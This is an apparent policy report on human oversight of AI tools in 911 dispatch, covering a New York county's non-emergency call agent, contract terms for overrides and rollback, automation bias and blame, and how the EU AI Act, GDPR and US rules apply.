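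Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls* describes the county's plan for non-emergency calls. Calls to the centre's ten-digit numbers would go straight to an AI agent made by Prepared. Staff would identify other non-emergency calls as they do now and transfer them to the agent. If a caller mentioned certain emergency words or scenarios, the agent would transfer the call to a person.

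Choosing that list of words and scenarios is a policy decision, just as setting an alert threshold is. If one in 200 of the county's 200,000 annual non-emergency calls were really an emergency, an agent that recognised 95% of those 1,000 emergencies would miss 50 a year. Both rates are invented, but a county should measure the real ones before it extends the agent to more calls.

The union relies on a recent law that, in the text published by the New York State Senate, forbids using AI in a way that results in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" of a county. The law separately forbids uses of AI that cause employees to lose their jobs or have their regular hours reduced. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 19 December 2025 as the date the protection began.

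The county had set out its position a year before the lawsuit. Julie Corn, who runs the 911 centre, told legislators that the AI tools were "not replacing human beings" and would relieve staff, according to the committee's October 2025 minutes. The same minutes describe the agent as the point "where a body is saved". That phrase may mean freeing a call-taker for emergencies rather than cutting jobs, since Corn also said the centre needed 17 more people.

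But showing that nobody lost a job would not answer the claim that duties were transferred. The June minutes describe calls that staff were passing to another person and would in future pass to the computer, which closely fits the ban's wording. The county might argue that answering calls is still its employees' duty because they still take emergency calls and any calls the agent returns. It had also chosen Prepared before the law covered counties, so a court may have to decide which duties count as "existing".

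No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The case may be the first of its kind, since *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical analysis by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, had found no formal disputes under the law. A ruling could also affect other counties, such as Oneida County, which began using Prepared's system for non-emergency calls in March (Oneida County, 2026).

The Manhattan Institute argues that the law blocks almost any use of AI for work that public employees now do, even if it would improve the service. Legislators also repealed the law's human-review requirements before they took effect. As a result, the law could stop a well-tested agent from taking over existing calls but allow a badly tested one to do work that no employee had done before. The law gives dispatchers a way to protect their work, but a dispute under it would not settle who should choose the thresholds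 and emergency words, whichever side won.

Bargaining could give dispatchers some influence over those choices. In Hamilton County, Ohio, a dispatchers' union objected that the county was introducing an AI answering system unilaterally, and demanded negotiations. By mid-July the county had put the plan on hold, according to WCPO's *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold* (2026). The county's communications director said the system would handle only non-emergency calls and free staff for emergencies. Negotiators could agree on how staff report the system's mistakes and who may pause it. But a union represents employees, whose interests sometimes differ from those of callers, so bargaining cannot replace a public decision.

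### Dividing the powers

It is reasonable for operators to decide individual cases, for administrators to change settings openly and reversibly, and for suppliers to change nothing without approval. In London in 1992, managers broke the first rule. In Seattle, dispatchers could still ignore prompts, and the department says it does not penalise them for doing so, but administrators did not act openly.

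The division needs several additions to work in practice:

- **Calls that no operator hears.** When an AI agent handles a whole call, no operator decides the case. The caller needs a quick way to reach a person, and staff should review a random sample of the calls that the agent completed.
- **Faults at night.** The shift supervisor's power to pause the software should not depend on finding an administrator. It should cover only pausing and switching between approved settings, so that a supervisor can't introduce an untested threshold at 3 a.m.
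- **Urgent repairs.** A supplier may need to fix a security flaw within hours. The contract can provide for fast approval if the supplier shows that the repair leaves the software's recommendations unchanged.
- **Problems that only operators see.** If operators override one type of alert unusually often, the administrator should have to review the setting and publish the decision.

To make a change reversible, the centre must keep the old setting and software version ready to restore. It should also set a review date and decide in advance what result would make it reverse the change. The invented centre could judge the extra needless dispatches after two weeks but would need several months to judge the missed arrests.

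Before approving a new version of the software, the agency can run a fixed set of past calls through it. Suppose the old and new versions each get 1,900 of 2,000 calls right, but the new one corrects 60 of the old errors and makes 60 new ones. Accuracy is still 95%, yet the new errors could all involve callers with the same accent. The agency should therefore look at every call on which the two versions disagree.

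Approval should cover retraining as well as new features, because retraining can change which calls the software flags even if nobody touches the threshold. Seattle's 2019 data-sharing agreement with Corti, which Beekman quotes, describes software that "trains itself by listening to actual calls" and continues to improve its model. The agreement predates the live prompts by years, so it doesn't show that Corti changed those without approval. Corti says that it does not own Seattle's data and may not use it to train models for other customers, but these limits don't restrict how it may change the city's software.

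A city could write these terms into its contract:

| Contract term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The city approves every change that could alter recommendations, including retraining | Changes in who gets an ambulance that no official chose |
| City staff can change thresholds and switch off each function themselves | Waiting for the supplier while a fault continues |
| The supplier keeps the previous version available | A bad update that nobody can reverse |
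| The city holds complete logs and can publish results | Dependence on the supplier's own figures |
| New functions stay off until the city approves them, even if the supplier changes hands | A new owner expanding the system through an update |

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that organisations assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating AI systems that do not perform as intended, and that they plan for failures in systems from outside suppliers. But it is written for organisations of every kind, so a 911 centre still has to decide which powers to give dispatchers and which to give directors.

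The city also has to be open about a system early, because a council that first hears of it after the purchase has less freedom to refuse. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil service law* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would require public employers to give notice when they intend to buy or deploy AI.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light led operators to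 believe a stuck-open valve had closed.

Public statements about Seattle's system could have this effect. A fire department official told Beekman that the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority", and Corti said that a trained dispatcher makes every determination. Both may be accurate. But if a patient died after a transfer to the nurse line, the statements would direct attention to the dispatcher, even though the department chose to use the prompts, Corti built the model behind them, and the city accepted slower ambulances for callers on that line.

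Relieving operators of all responsibility would be a mistake, however, because people who feel less responsible may check less, as the students in Skitka's study seem to have done. Matching responsibility to control is fairer. A dispatcher who had clear contrary evidence, enough time and an easy way to override should answer for accepting a wrong recommendation. The administrator who approved the screen should answer for it if the screen hid the evidence, and the supplier should answer for it if the supplier changed the model without permission.

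To apply that test, an investigator needs to know what the dispatcher saw, how long they had to respond and what else they were handling. The centre should also record the software version, the settings in force and the name of the official who approved them. Central Current reported that Onondaga County planned to save the call recording, the call-taker's notes and the AI transcript separately, and to let staff edit only the notes. An investigator could then check whether the transcript left out something the caller said. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked which of these records staff would act on. The centre should decide this before a call is disputed.

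Staffing matters as much as records, because nobody can fairly blame a dispatcher for missing an error they had no time to look for. A centre also needs enough people to take over when the software stops. Onondaga's 200,000 non-emergency calls a year average about 23 an hour. If each call took three minutes, a figure assumed here for illustration, they would create 69 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy more than one additional call-taker around the clock. If the county left those posts empty because an AI agent usually did the work, the remaining staff would have to take the calls during an outage, and whoever set the staffing level would be responsible for the resulting delays.

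## What does the law require of human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers to build emergency dispatch software that people can oversee, and agencies to assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene. Neither duty applies before December 2027. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so most of the material on oversight available to American 911 centres is advice.

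### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 5(d) of its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or sets priorities for dispatching them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples:

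| System | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| An assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Software that flags urgent calls still waiting in the queue | High-risk |
| A wildfire tool that recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Transcription that picks out keywords | Not on the list |
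| Disaster forecasting with no link to dispatch | Not on the list |
| Weather analysis that helps commanders position crews in advance | On the list, but exempt as preparatory work |

The second row closely matches Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts. Dispatchers there could ignore an alert, but under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so adding an "Accept" button would not exempt a supplier from the duties.

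The exemption in the last row weakens this principle. The weather tool is exempt because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm its results, but people also make the final decision with the wildfire tool. The difference seems to be how close the output comes to an instruction. A supplier might therefore try to avoid the duties by changing "Send two crews to the north ridge" to "High fire risk on the north ridge". That change could reduce the tool's influence on people, since biased advice in the mental health experiment influenced them less when it only flagged a feature of the situation.

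The list is also hard to apply to transcription. It includes listening for keywords that help classify a call, but not picking out keywords. A transcript that shows "not breathing" in red falls somewhere between the two. If the transcript feeds a triage score, the European Commission would treat the transcription and scoring tools as one high-risk system.

The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so details may change.

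Older dispatch software may fall outside the Act because it isn't AI in the legal sense. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. A CAD system that looks up each incident code in a priority table is probably not covered, and London's 1992 system probably wouldn't have been either.

Most ordinary city scheduling is also outside the list:

- **Bus spacing.** The list includes safety components in road traffic. Under an amendment set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used solely for efficiency or optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Bad advice on holding buses, like that in Chicago, would mainly lengthen waits. Software that controls traffic signals is much more likely to be covered.
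- **Inspections.** No entry on the list covers ranking restaurants by their likely violations.
- **Staff.** Software becomes high-risk if it allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. A bus agency that used its holding software to score drivers' obedience would probably bring it onto the list.

Two of the systems described earlier would be hard to classify in Europe. One is a camera system that alerts school safety staff to a possible gun. Under the draft, software that raises an alert without an emergency call counts only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders, so the camera system might not qualify, even though police may respond. The other is an AI agent on a non-emergency line that transfers callers who mention certain emergency words. It separates emergencies from other calls, but its supplier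 could argue that people do not make emergency calls to that number.

### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for dispatch systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

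A city that starts using a triage tool in 2026 and leaves its design unchanged therefore has until August 2030 to comply. If the supplier redesigns the tool in 2028, the duties apply from then. This gives cities a reason to buy before the deadline and to put off improvements afterwards. Retraining the tool would also trigger the duties if it counts as a significant change.

Some lighter duties already apply. Suppliers must design AI that talks to people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. Suppliers and agencies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

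### Article 14 at a dispatch desk

The European Commission's *Article 14* places duties mainly on the supplier, who must deliver a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

**Operators must be able to understand the system's limits and monitor it.** A call-taker using a cardiac arrest alert should know roughly how many alerts are false and how many arrests the software misses. They should also be able to notice a malfunction. The display in the Copenhagen trial might well have failed this requirement, because dispatchers could not tell whether the software was running.

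**The duty to stay aware of automation bias** is the weakest of the five because it does not require fewer errors. A supplier might try to satisfy it with a page in the manual, but explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's study only partly reduced their errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if a supplier improves the screen, it cannot control how many other jobs the dispatcher has to do while looking at it.

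**Interpreting the output correctly.** The supplier of a tool like the Swedish one would have to make clear that red and orange markers show the model's confidence, not how ill the patient is. The supplier would not have to prove that dispatchers act on this distinction.

A dispatcher must be able to disregard, override or reverse the software's output, for example by sending Ambulance 7 when the software proposes Ambulance 12, or by recalling Ambulance 12 if it has already left. This applies "in any particular situation", so software that allowed overrides only for minor incidents would be hard to defend. The article sets no limit on how long an override may take, so software could arguably comply even if rejecting a proposal took much longer than accepting it.

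The person must be able to **stop the system** "in a safe state". Stopping the software does not by itself make a dispatch centre safe, because people keep calling. A sensible reading is that staff must still have a current list of incidents and vehicles, and that an AI agent must pass its unfinished calls to a person.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action in advance. Software could send ambulances by itself and still comply if staff could monitor it and reverse its decisions. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Suppliers and agencies can therefore choose whether staff approve each action or veto the ones they disagree with.

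### What the agency must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency that uses the system to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 26's requirement for authority fills a gap in Article 14. If managers today forbade dispatchers to override a high-risk system, as London's managers did in 1992, the supplier could still have met its duty under Article 14 by providing an override button, but the agency would probably have breached Article 26.

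"Support" is vaguer. A dispatcher with no time to look at a fifth of the recommendations hardly has the support needed to oversee them, but the article gives no staffing figure. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes the Act as a framework for keeping control over AI rather than a set of rigid rules. That flexibility suits centres of different sizes, but it makes it harder for a dispatcher to prove that a centre has fewer staff than the law requires.

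According to RTR, an Austrian regulator, an agency that controls the input data must also make sure the data suit the system's purpose and are sufficiently representative. For dispatch, these data would plausibly include vehicle positions and road closures. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that the agency must monitor the system and, if a risk appears, inform others and stop using it. A city that can switch off its software only through the supplier will struggle to stop using it promptly.

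Article 26 also requires agencies to keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and to inform workers' representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. The dispatchers' union in Hamilton County, Ohio, demanded negotiation, which goes further than being informed. Before first using a system, public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight.

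### Decisions made solely by software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law that contains safeguards.

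An agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, treats a decision as solely automated if no human meaningfully intervenes. The authority's final guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A dispatcher who sees only an incident code and a proposed ambulance would have trouble doing so.

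In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could claim that Article 22 didn't apply to them, the agency because it had decided nothing and the lender because a person had made its decision.

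A dispatch centre that relies on a supplier's risk score resembles that lender, but it is uncertain how far the judgment applies:

- **Effect on the person.** Delaying an ambulance to a cardiac arrest is surely significant. A few minutes' difference for a sprained ankle may not be.
- **Strength of reliance.** Swedish dispatchers usually chose the marked patient, which looks like strong reliance, but many of those choices would have been the same without the marker. The judgment does not say whether such choices count, or set a percentage.
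- **Who made the score.** SCHUFA produced scores as its own business. A dispatch supplier often handles data on a city's instructions, and then the city would probably be responsible for the score.
- **Other law.** A national law could authorise automated triage, though using health data would need a further justification, such as a substantial public interest. A separate directive covers much police work.

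Even where Article 22 applies, the right to contest a decision does little for someone still waiting for an ambulance. It is more useful afterwards, if it helps a patient or an auditor find out why the software gave a call low priority.

### The United States

The closest US federal equivalent to Article 14 is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including safety-critical uses in emergency services, but it binds only federal agencies. A Texas law on AI took effect in January 2026. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA) and APCO International write professional standards for 911 centres.

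| Source | Does it bind a city's 911 centre? | What it requires or advises |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI and public employees | Yes, in New York | Do not transfer employees' existing duties to AI |
| Texas's AI law | Yes, in Texas | Tell people when they are dealing with a government AI system |
| OMB's memorandum | No | Provide training, human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
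| NIST's risk framework | No | Assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating AI |
| NTIA's paper on 911 | No | Use AI for triage, transcription and translation |
| NENA's 2020 call-answering standard | Only if a law or contract adopts it | Answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds |
| APCO International's CAD requirements | Only if the buyer puts them in a contract | Let dispatchers override recommendations, correct records and divert crews |

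Neither of the binding state laws in the table requires an override button. New York's repealed human-review requirements would have come closest to regulating the quality of oversight. In Texas, callers who reached a tool like New Orleans's crash agent would have to be told it was AI. This would help them ask for a person but would not guarantee that one was available.

Civil rights law also applies to 911 centres, though it concerns results more than oversight. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires centres to give people with disabilities direct access to emergency telephone services. A centre could break the law by using a tool that repeatedly failed callers with speech impairments, even if a trained dispatcher supervised the tool.

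If something goes wrong, a court may use professional standards as evidence of what a careful centre would have done. But many states protect 911 centres from ordinary negligence claims, which weakens the pressure to follow those standards. For most American cities, the contract with the supplier is therefore the best place to make oversight compulsory. A city could copy the five abilities in Article 14 into the contract and add what the article omits, such as a maximum time for an override.

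### Can oversight rules do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that they can make matters worse. Green argues that people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies assign to them, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed software look acceptable and shifts the blame for failures from agencies and suppliers to operators.

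The GDPR is more exposed to this criticism than the AI Act. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions. A decision with a meaningful reviewer falls outside that restriction, so an agency benefits from claiming its reviewers are effective. Under the AI Act, a dispatch system generally stays on the high-risk list however many people supervise it, and its supplier must still meet separate requirements such as accuracy.

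The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, shares many of Green's concerns. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions. Two are about the technology: that it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Others include the beliefs that people and machines always work better together and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The AI Act partly addresses several of the rest:

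| Mistaken assumption | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators have the authority to decide | Authority for those who oversee the system | How managers treat someone whose override was wrong |
| Operators have suitable controls | A way to override and stop the system | How quick and easy these must be |
| Operators know what to do | Competence and training | How many errors they should catch |
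| Explanations improve oversight | Output that people can interpret | Whether explanations help them notice errors |
| Operators have suitable intentions | No specific duty in Article 14 | Targets that reward speed over checking |

Formal authority to override an algorithm can fail in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated welfare debt notices, but many processed them without a proper check because managers set volume targets. A dispatch centre that ranks staff by how fast they assign ambulances could create similar pressure.

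The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. None of these examples comes from dispatch, and because they are all failures, they cannot show how often oversight fails. They do show that a right to override is of little use if the employer discourages people from using it.

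Defenders of oversight rules can accept most of this and still want the rules. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements, not as a way to make up for bad software. The EDPS also treats oversight as one safeguard among several. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets out four conditions for effective oversight, all of which agencies can improve: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. In a checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS (2026) adds that oversight should be more formal and robust where the risk to people is high.

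Removing the requirement would also leave operators with no legal claim to an override, so they would depend on the goodwill of managers and suppliers to get one.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee software is too general for dispatch. The pathologists and Allegheny County's screeners, who had their own information to compare with the software's output, caught many errors. The claim is much stronger for a dispatcher who must approve an ambulance every minute and sees little more than the software's proposal. A rule that counts such approval as oversight deserves Green's criticism.

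Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then review both. This goes further than Article 14, which requires that people can override the software but sets no minimum for how many errors they catch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) also concludes that EU law falls short on the quality of oversight.

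A legal duty to produce evidence of how well staff catch errors would be hard for small centres to meet, because they handle too few cases to measure it. Centres using the same software could pool their results, but only if they used similar screens and gave staff similar amounts of time to decide. Otherwise, good results from a well-staffed centre could make oversight look adequate in one where nobody has time to check.
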